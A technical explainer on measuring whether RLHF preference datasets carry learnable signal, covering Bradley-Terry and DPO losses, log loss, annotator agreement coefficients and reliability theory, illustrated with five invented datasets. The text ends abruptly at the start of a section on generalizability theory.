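# Measuring whether a preference dataset carries learnable signal before training on it

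## What preference data records and how it can fail

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two language model responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator chose. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. Developers use these datasets late in training, when a model already writes fluently and follows instructions, to move it toward answers that people like better. The general technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits aims that nobody can write as a formula, such as tact or clarity, because most people can pick the better of two answers even when they could not write a good one themselves.

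Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a single human label costs about a dollar or more and that a smallish contract with a labeling company costs roughly $500,000. Lambert also thinks it likely that millions of dollars have gone into data that no final model used. Because of this expense, developers want to check before the main training run whether the labels contain anything a model can learn, and whether it is what they wanted to teach.

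### Where the labels come from

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset as made by sampling a prompt, then two responses to it, then a label. The prompts and responses limit what the labels can record. If the two responses to each prompt are always both secular or both traditional in outlook, annotators cannot express a preference between those outlooks, however many labels the developer buys.

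A comparison of two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, shows how much the choice of responses matters. Annotators for both were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and the paired responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model that was asked for four answers with "diverse values", and those differ in substance. A developer can look for such differences before paying for any labels.

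Careful human labeling can put several steps between an annotator's choice and the published label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a dataset of about 40,000 pairs with responses from 17 models. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. They chose among six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team dropped every pair in which any annotator had found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgments closest to each other, discarded the pair if those three were still too far apart, and otherwise averaged them. Pairs that averaged to a tie stayed in the release, but the team did not train on them. This filtering accounts for part of the high agreement among the remaining labels.

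According to Lambert, an AI judge does the same job for less than a cent. The developer shows a language model the prompt and both responses, often with some written principles, and asks which response is better. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 110,000 labels this way from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving it a random persona for each judgment to widen the range of views. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias". An AI judge's mistakes tend to be systematic, so collecting more of its labels does not average them out. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which judged the responses in two widely used datasets, is known to favor its own responses.

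### What training does with a pair

Most methods of training on preference pairs rest on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.247), or about 0.80. Scores of 6.4 and 5 also give 0.80, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.50.

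A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs such a score for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across the dataset, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is therefore a classifier, and it will use any feature that helps predict the label. The developer then tunes the main language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

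Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. In their method, DPO for short, the language model's own probabilities supply the score of a response y:

r(y) = β × ln(probability of y under the tuned model / probability of y under the starting model)

β is a constant that the developer sets. The full expression has another term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose β is 0.1, and tuning has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 6 and lowered that of the rejected response by 8. The scores are then 0.6 and −0.8, the difference is 1.4, and the Bradley-Terry probability is again 0.80. DPO minimizes the same kind of loss as reward-model training, so a fault in the labels affects the language model with either method.

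Some problems with preference data remain however carefully people collect and check the labels. The labels don't show whether the chosen response is good, and Lambert notes that both responses in a pair may be wrong. A plain choice also records which response is preferred but not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this can lead training far from the best available model, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In their smallest example, a model must use one strategy for three queries. The most useful strategy overall is not the best on any single query, and standard RLHF picks a different one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it gives each response a single score.

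### Entropy and log loss

Comparing predictors of a label requires a score that accounts for their confidence, such as log loss. A predictor's log loss is the average, over all pairs, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label. It is measured in bits, and lower is better.

| Probability given to the likelier label | Loss when that label comes up | Loss when the other comes up | Average, if the probability is accurate |
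|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.322 bits | 2.322 bits | 0.722 bits |
| 90% | 0.152 bits | 3.322 bits | 0.469 bits |

The last column is also the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain the label is. For a two-way label that comes out one way with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A predictor's log loss equals the entropy of the label when its probabilities match the real frequencies, and is higher otherwise. Overconfidence can make it much higher. A predictor that picks the right response in 80 percent of pairs, but always assigns its pick 99 percent, has a log loss of 1.34 bits. That is worse than the 1 bit of a predictor that has learned nothing and always assigns 50 percent to each response. This problem can't be detected from accuracy alone.

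Li and colleagues treat each label as a random draw in this sense. Some share of the population would choose response B over response A, and the label is the choice of one member. They prove that a predictor gets the best expected log score by reporting exactly that share, as long as the share is not too close to 0 or 1. On a pair that splits people evenly, then, the ideal prediction is 50 percent, and a loss of 1 bit there is no fault of the model. (Training software mostly works with natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 bit appears in its output as 0.693.)

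### Three questions about a label

"Data quality" can refer to whether a preference label would come out the same if it were collected again, whether a model can predict it, or whether it measures the right thing. A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated with another annotator, or with the same one on another day. One common measure is kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. Noise often lowers reliability. It is variation in labels that nothing in the prompt, the responses or the annotator's identity predicts. Some noise comes from slips and haste, and some arises because the annotator has no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of a generic greeting, which engages no real preference although the task still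 requires a rating.

Much of the disagreement between annotators is not noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two human-labeled datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39 percent of pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. In samples of these pairs, it traced over 75 percent of the disagreements to causes such as verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators differed over which response they preferred. If an annotator always prefers short answers, knowing who labeled a pair makes the label predictable.

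Signal is whatever in the prompt and responses helps predict the label. How much of it is learnable depends on the model, and the concept of usable information makes this dependence precise. Real datasets contain a fair amount of signal but leave much unexplained. Movva and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on each of several public datasets and found an average AUC of 0.766. AUC measures how well predictions are ranked, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. They also note that a model can learn any feature that correlates with people's choices, even if it doesn't cause them.

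Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its makers intended to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and applies that reading every time. The annotator would give the same answers a month later, and a model could learn them, but they would still be wrong if the developer meant emotional support.

Spurious signal is signal that a model can learn but that the developer did not collect the data to teach. It often comes from a confound, a feature that varies with the quality the data should capture. The best-known confound is length, which is awkward to deal with because it partly reflects real preferences. People often favor detailed answers, and detailed answers run long, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which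 balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. Flattery is similar in that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that chosen responses in three public datasets were somewhat more validating on average, and that the gaps were often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

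A modest bias in the labels may be enough to mislead a model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular reward models and found that annotators chose a response with list-style formatting over one without it 65.5 percent of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these rewritten pairs, people's choices had a slight negative correlation with the exaggerated feature (−0.12 on average), while the reward models' choices had a positive one (+0.36). The human sample is small, at 100 pairs per feature with three judgments each, but the gap is wide and suggests that the models had learned to favor features that their annotators did not.

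### Five invented datasets

Real datasets mix these faults, which makes it hard to tell which one a given check responds to. Five hypothetical datasets can separate them. In each, the developer wants to teach a model quality. Every pair has one better response and one longer response, and these are the same response in exactly half the pairs, so length does not predict quality. The response in first position wins half the time. Any randomness in a judgment is independent each time a pair is judged, whether by a second annotator or by the first one again.

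| Dataset | How every judgment comes about |
|---|---|
| A | The annotator chooses the better response 80 percent of the time |
| B | The annotator flips a fair coin |
| C | The annotator chooses the longer response 90 percent of the time |
| D | Half the annotators always choose the better response, and the other half always choose the worse one |
| E | All annotators always choose the response with a certain property, such as code that runs, which a small model cannot read from the text |

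Dataset A is sound data with ordinary mistakes. B repeats the problem of the generic greeting on a large scale, and its labels are noise by construction. C has a strong, simple pattern that is entirely spurious. D is an extreme version of the disagreement over verbosity that Zhang and colleagues found, in which each annotator is perfectly consistent but the two groups have opposite preferences. In E, the property that determines the labels is the quality the developer wants to teach. A small model does not detect it in the text, though a larger model that can follow the code might. In A to D, a model of any size can detect both quality and length.

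The least realistic assumption in the setup is that quality and length are independent. In a real version of C, the longer response would often be better too, and many of the labels would look right to a reader.

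## Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest check on preference labels is to have two or more annotators judge some of the same pairs independently and count how often they choose the same response. This requires no model. A developer can pay for multiple labels on a few hundred pairs and single labels for the rest.

### Agreement and kappa by hand

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, with these results:

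| | Second annotator chooses response 1 | Second annotator chooses response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chooses response 1 | 42 | 10 | 52 |
| First annotator chooses response 2 | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 42 + 30 = 72 pairs, so their raw agreement, P_o, is 0.72. They would agree on many pairs even if neither read the responses. The first annotator chooses response 1 in 52 percent of pairs and the second in 60 percent. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose response 1 in 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.312 of the pairs and response 2 in 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.192. Chance agreement, P_e, is the sum, 0.504. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance toward perfect agreement:

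κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.72 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.44

Kappa is negative when annotators agree less often than chance would predict.

With a sample of 100 pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 percentage points on the agreement and 0.18 on kappa, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.61. With 1,000 pairs, the margins shrink to about 3 points and 0.06. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these coefficients, recommends always reporting confidence intervals.

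### More annotators, missing labels and graded choices

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa allows more. If n annotators judge pair i, and n_ij of them choose option j, the agreement on that pair is

P_i = Σ_j n_ij (n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With three annotators, agreement on a response pair is 1 if they are unanimous and 1/3 if they split two to one. If 60 percent of pairs are unanimous and the rest split, average agreement is 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73. Chance agreement is Σ_j p_j², where p_j is the share of all labels that went to option j. If each option gets half the labels, chance agreement is 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.47. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels on every pair, but different people can label different pairs.

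Krippendorff's alpha drops this requirement. It is defined through disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same pair, and D_e is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Pairs can have different numbers of labels, but those with only one are excluded. For plain two-way choices with no labels missing, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that they differ only by a factor of M/(M − 1) in the expected disagreement, where M is the total number of labels.

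Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement, P_e, differently. If one of two options receives a share p of the labels, AC1 sets P_e to 2p(1 − p), while Fleiss' kappa sets it to p² + (1 − p)². Both estimates equal 0.5 when p is 0.5, but as one label becomes more common, AC1's estimate falls and kappa's rises. In the table of 100 pairs, where labels are fairly balanced, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are both 0.43 and AC1 is 0.45.

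Graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better", call for partial credit, which weighted kappa gives by penalizing disagreements according to their distance on the scale. With the common quadratic weights, a disagreement of four steps is penalized sixteen times as heavily as a disagreement of one. Alpha can do the same for any number of annotators, because its user chooses how to measure the distance between labels. But if one annotator finds response 1 slightly better and another finds response 2 slightly better, the penalty is no larger than if both prefer response 1, one slightly and the other strongly. Only the first disagreement changes which response a reward model learns to favor, so agreement on direction is worth reporting separately.

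| Design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, two options | Cohen's kappa |
| Several annotators, same number of labels on every pair | Fleiss' kappa |
| Number of labels varies between pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Graded preferences, or ties treated as the middle of the scale | Weighted kappa for two annotators, alpha with a graded distance for more |
| One label much more common than the other | Kappa and AC1 together, with raw agreement and the share of each label |

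### Agreement in the five invented datasets

In dataset A, two annotators agree when both choose the better response or both choose the worse one, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of pairs. The first response wins half the time in all five datasets, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 2 × agreement − 1.

| Dataset | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A, better response 80 percent of the time | 0.68 | 0.36 |
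| B, coin flips | 0.50 | 0 |
| C, longer response 90 percent of the time | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| D, two groups with opposite preferences | 0.50 | 0 |
| E, a property the small model cannot read | 1 | 1 |

C has a much higher kappa than A, although A's labels are about quality and C's are about length. Kappa measures consistency, so it can be high when annotators share a shortcut. AI judges may well share shortcuts too. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that language models tended to agree with each other more than human annotators did, and considered this a possible sign of bias.

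B and D get identical scores, though the labels in B carry no signal and those in D follow a perfectly consistent pattern. Two randomly chosen annotators in D belong to the same group half the time, and they always agree when they do and never agree when they don't. The average hides this pattern, but a table of agreement between each pair of annotators shows it, since the entries are all 1 or 0 in D, whereas in B they are all near 0.5. A developer who hired only two annotators for D would measure a kappa of 1 if they belonged to the same group and −1 if they didn't.

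Annotators in real data rarely separate into groups so cleanly. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, three people compared responses. Two pairs of raters agreed on 61.2 and 62.6 percent of choices, and the third pair on 49.1 percent. The raters in the third pair also differed most in age, sex and mental health history. Three people are too few to generalize from, but a developer with dozens of annotators could test for such groups if enough of them judged the same items.

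### When one label dominates

Kappa can be close to zero while annotators agree on almost everything. An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants know when to apply a user's remembered preferences. Two people checked 200 of its items. When asked whether the two situations in an item formed a properly controlled comparison, one checker answered yes 200 times and the other 199 times. They agreed on 99.5 percent of items, but kappa was 0.000 because chance agreement was also 1 × 0.995 = 0.995. When asked whether the preference applied in each situation, they agreed 99.25 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.985. Each item was built to contain one yes and one no, so the answers were nearly balanced.

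Some authors call this the kappa paradox, but the low value is informative. If there is only one exception in 200 and only one checker flagged it, there is no evidence that the two can recognize the same exceptions. A third question, whether the request was natural and answerable, gave a similar result. The checkers agreed on 97.75 percent of 400 judgments, but kappa was −0.010 because one found three faulty cases and the other found six, with none in common.

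AC1 is much higher than kappa when one answer is rare. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) asked 46 annotators whether documents fully resolved a search query, and only 11.8 percent of the answers were yes. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, although both correspond to raw agreement of about 88 percent. They differ only because the estimate of chance agreement is 0.79 for kappa and 0.21 for AC1.

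AC1 can be high even when annotators answer at random, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a corrected kappa. If two annotators read nothing and answer yes at random 95 percent of the time, they agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of cases. Kappa is 0, as it should be for random answers, but AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.90. Menzner and Leidner point out this weakness and advise choosing the coefficient before seeing the results, then reporting the raw agreement and label shares with it.

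For ordinary two-way preferences, randomizing which response appears first largely removes the problem. If annotators have no strong habit of choosing by position, "first" and "second" each win about half the time, and small departures from an even split barely raise chance agreement above 0.5. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in NVIDIA's dataset of the same name, the second response won 41.6 percent of pairs and the first 36.5 percent, with the rest averaging to a tie. Leaving out the ties, chance agreement is 0.502. Even a 60–40 imbalance raises it only to 0.52.

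This holds only if kappa is computed on the positions that annotators saw. Many files store the chosen response in one column and the rejected one in another, so a label taken from those columns never varies. Deliberately recoding the labels can show whether annotators agree on anything besides length. If the labels in dataset C are rewritten as "longer" and "shorter", agreement stays at 0.82, but chance agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0, because the annotators shared only a preference for length. The same recoding leaves dataset A's kappa at 0.36.

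Frequent ties can make the labels imbalanced again, which raises chance agreement. If annotators call 90 percent of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, chance agreement is 0.815. A moderate number of ties lowers chance agreement, because a third option makes accidental matches rarer. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's preference data, annotators chose the first response 43 percent of the time, the second 37 percent and neither 20 percent, which puts chance agreement at 0.36. Their raw agreement of 59 percent therefore gives a kappa of about 0.36, compared with 0.18 for the same raw agreement on a balanced two-way choice.

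Most responses are harmless, so safety labels are lopsided. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because some of its questions were answered "no" almost every time. Any label with a rare category can have high raw agreement but low kappa. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checking machine-made annotations agreed 92.6 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.067, because nearly everything they checked was correct.

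### Agreement in published preference datasets

Agreement on preferences has been modest since the first experiments with language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25 percent. They agreed with their hired labelers on only 38 percent of sentiment tasks and 46 percent of summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its labelers agreed on 72 percent of choices between two options. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6 percent agreement among the people who labeled its training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group that had not taken the screening test.

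*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63 percent, for Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data. It measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, so it does not show how well crowdworkers agreed with each other. The team had also already removed the crowdworkers' weakest preferences from the data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65 percent for crowdworkers who weighed helpfulness and safety in a single choice.

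The kappas marked "implied" in the table are calculated as if all options won equally often. The weighted kappas are for graded preferences and are not directly comparable with the others.

| Source and labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, researchers, four options | 60% | 0.47 implied |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers | 72% | 0.44 implied |
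| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, training labelers | 72.6% | 0.45 implied |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers against crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 implied |
| *Safe RLHF*, one combined question | 61.65% | 0.23 implied |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | – | 0.268 weighted |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | – | 0.389 weighted |
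| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | – | 0.489 weighted |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | – | 0.878 weighted |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | – | 0.890 weighted |

The two highest values come from datasets that NVIDIA had filtered for agreement. NVIDIA reported kappa at each stage of filtering HelpSteer2-Preference, starting at 0.489 on the raw labels. Kappa rose to 0.843 after NVIDIA kept the three closest judgments for each pair and dropped widely disputed pairs, as it also did for HelpSteer3-Preference. Removing pairs that averaged to a tie raised it to 0.878.

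This filtering raises kappa even when the labels are random. Suppose five annotators label each pair in dataset B by flipping a coin. At least three of any five two-way votes match, so keeping the three most similar votes produces perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is surely smaller for NVIDIA's data, because its scale has six grades and many pairs had fewer than five annotators. Still, the kappa before filtering, 0.489, is the better guide to how reproducible one person's judgment was. A developer comparing datasets should ask for kappa before filtering.

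### What the thresholds rest on

Papers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". These labels come from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch, who called the divisions arbitrary. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, but adds in a footnote that many texts argue for 0.80. James notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted, and cites researchers who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and prefer to compare a study's agreement with that of a replication.

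None of these thresholds is based on how well a model learns from the labels. A minimum of 0.60 would reject dataset A, which is sound, and accept C, from which a model learns only length. Recent preference studies would mostly fall below it too. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 and an ordinal alpha of 0.59 for three raters who compared 400 pairs of responses for dementia caregivers, with three possible labels. Schmidt and colleagues' annotators, whose grades imply a choice between two lists of search results, reached 72.1 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.421. Low agreement between individual labels can also be acceptable when a project averages the labels of several annotators.

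### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys research on annotator disagreement. It traces disagreement to the items, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation.

Agreement depends heavily on which pairs are compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 80 percent of the time when comparing a human-written summary with one from an early model, but about 65 percent when both summaries came from the same well-trained model. Agreement rose to about 95 percent after they discussed the comparisons. Discussion presumably corrected some misreadings, but it also lets people persuade each other, so the 95 percent figure does not measure independent agreement. In one hard example, based on a post by an anxious bride-to-be, one summary captures the gist but attributes doubts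 to her that she never expressed, while the other is accurate but misses most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Agreement therefore depends partly on the models that wrote the responses, and will tend to fall as those models improve and their responses become harder to tell apart.

The wording of the task also affects agreement. When the *Safe RLHF* team asked crowdworkers about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, compared with 61.65 percent on the combined question. People who agree that an answer is both useful and risky may still weigh the two differently.

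Clearer instructions can raise agreement more. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) studied the coding of political texts, which is related to preference labeling but not the same task. The three each labeled 100 texts, then rewrote the instructions with explicit rules for mixed cases and labeled the same texts again. Alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Having written the rules and seen the texts before probably helped them. But that familiarity cannot explain why most of the recent language models they tested also agreed more with the human coders under the new instructions.

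Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether the format of the question affects agreement. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two people judging every item. Each annotator rated responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two responses to the same prompts. Agreement was nearly equal, with weighted kappas of 0.38 for preferences inferred from the ratings and 0.40 for direct choices, so the study does not support the common belief that comparing is easier than rating.

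The items that caused serious disagreement were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that difficulty depends mainly on the design of the task. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because, with two annotators per item, a single careless answer can make an item seem ambiguous, and these mistakes would fall on different items each time even if the format stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to repeat one format with the same annotators.

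Differences in taste are the best-documented cause of disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues sampled disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and broke them down by cause as follows, with some pairs having several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
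| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |

These percentages are approximate because the samples were small and the researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from the texts. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. The researchers also left out pairs on which all annotators reported ties or slight preferences, where careless or arbitrary choices may be more common.

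### Disagreement as noise and as information

Many developers treat disagreement as noise, with some reason. Some of it does come from error, such as when an annotator misses a false claim or misunderstands the instructions. Discussion and clearer rules greatly increase agreement, which suggests that much disagreement is avoidable. A pair without a clear winner also tells a standard reward model little about which response to favor. HelpSteer2-Preference excluded pairs that averaged to a tie on these grounds. It also cites earlier results in which 70-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's data and other early datasets scored no more than 60 percent on a set of difficult comparisons, while one trained on the more carefully collected HelpSteer2 scored above 80 percent. It attributes the difference to poor labels, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

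In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue against removing disagreement because doing so removes real differences between people. They argue that annotators who weigh accuracy, brevity or empathy differently are not making errors, and that merging their votes into one label creates an artificial consensus. They want dataset makers to recruit a wider range of annotators and publish every individual label. Their position paper contains no new experiments, and they acknowledge that telling real variation from error is difficult in practice.

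Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how merging annotators' ratings affects a model. They trained one on HelpSteer2's merged ratings and measured the average gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most called it a tie, and 1.22 where they disagreed. The model's scores were therefore still fairly far apart on pairs that had divided annotators. Reward models trained to predict a distribution of scores were better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones, with an AUC 0.16 higher.

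Selecting for agreement has another drawback. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a study of summarization, warns that maximizing agreement may leave comparisons from which a model learns only superficial lessons. People agree most easily when one response is plainly bad, and a capable model has little left to learn from these pairs.

Both positions describe part of any real dataset, but a developer can estimate the proportions only if the dataset keeps the individual labels. If it stores only the majority choice, the developer cannot tell B from D. If it stores every label with an anonymous annotator number, the developer can check whether knowing who judged a pair helps to predict the choice. In D, knowing the annotator predicts the choice perfectly once the better response is known, while in B it does not help.

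## Reliability coefficients and the ceiling they set

Kappa describes how consistent single labels are. Developers often collect several labels for each pair and train on their average or majority, which is usually more consistent than any one label. Psychologists who had the same problem with exam questions worked out the size of this improvement early in the twentieth century. Their theory also helps estimate how well any model could predict the labels. That limit is usually higher than the rate at which humans agree, though many people assume the two are the same.

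### Observed scores and true scores

Classical test theory treats every measurement as a sum:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E random error. The true score is the average that endless repetition of the measurement would give, so it includes any consistent bias. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

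For a preference pair, let X be 1 if the annotator chooses response 1 and 0 otherwise. The true score is p, the share of the annotator pool who would choose response 1. In dataset A, p is 0.8 when response 1 is better and 0.2 when it is worse. It is always 0.3 away from its average of 0.5, so its variance is 0.3² = 0.09. A balanced two-way label has a variance of 0.25, so the reliability is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. Dataset A's kappa is also 0.36, because kappa equals the reliability of a single label when both labels are equally common and all annotators come from one pool.

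If two annotators' labels correlate at ρ, each annotator's labels correlate with the true score at √ρ. In dataset A, these correlations are 0.36 and 0.6. The second is higher because the true score doesn't contain the random error that both annotators' labels do.

### Averaging several labels

When several annotators judge a pair, their errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k labels:

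ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For three labels in dataset A, this is 1.08 / 1.72, or 0.63. Five labels reach 0.74, and it takes 16 to reach 0.90.

| Dataset | One label | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better response 80 percent of the time | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| B, coin flips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, longer response 90 percent of the time | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| D, two groups with opposite preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
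| E, a property the small model cannot read | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Extra labels don't help with dataset D, because the pool as a whole splits evenly on every pair. The formula applies to averages, and majority votes behave slightly differently. In dataset A, the majority of three annotators picks the better response in 89.6 percent of pairs, and the majority of five does so in 94.2 percent.

Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, estimates the reliability of a combined score directly from the data. It requires the same k annotators to judge every pair:

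α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the annotators' variances / variance of their total)

Suppose three annotators label dataset A, and each annotator's labels have a variance of 0.25, for a sum of 0.75. If their choices were unrelated, the number of votes for response 1 would also have a variance of 0.75. Because the annotators tend to agree, totals of 0 and 3 are more common and the variance is 1.29. Alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 0.75 / 1.29) = 0.63, the same value the Spearman-Brown formula gives.

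A high alpha shows only that the annotators have something in common. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, warns that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be reliably measuring which models had seen the questions in training.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. It suits graded scales, and researchers report it either for one rater or for the average of several. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports both. Three Bangla speakers rated how well emoji strings chosen by language models captured the emotion in a sentence. The ICC was 0.116 for one rater and 0.282 for the average of three, again in line with Spearman-Brown. The ordinary correlations between raters were about 0.17, higher than the single-rater ICC, because correlation ignores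 differences in raters' average scores. One rater averaged 4.35 out of 5 and another 2.86, and this version of the ICC counts such differences as error.

The average of enough labels can be almost perfectly reliable even if single labels are mostly noise. In a simulated benchmark described by Stanford AIMS Lab, one graded answer has a reliability of about 0.09. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for the average of a hundred such answers.

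Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people where in a chatbot's answer an advertisement should go, offering two of four positions at a time, with six questions about each comparison. They repeatedly split the source conversations into random halves and estimated how popular each position was in each half. The reliability was at least 0.95 for all six questions. Yet the best model they tested, which they had trained on the same kind of data, predicted single judgments ("A", "B" or "tie") correctly only 50.5 percent of the time when the advertisement carried a label and 55.8 percent when it didn't. Both results can hold because each popularity score is based on hundreds of judgments, while the model had to predict them one by one. Ai and colleagues note that their reliability figures do not set a human ceiling. A developer who sees a high reliability figure for a dataset should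 check whether it describes single judgments or scores that combine many.

### Splitting the variance

Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into one error term. Generalizability theory divides it by source. For labels on preference pairs, the variance has four parts:

Var(label) = pairs + annotators + pairs × annotators + residual

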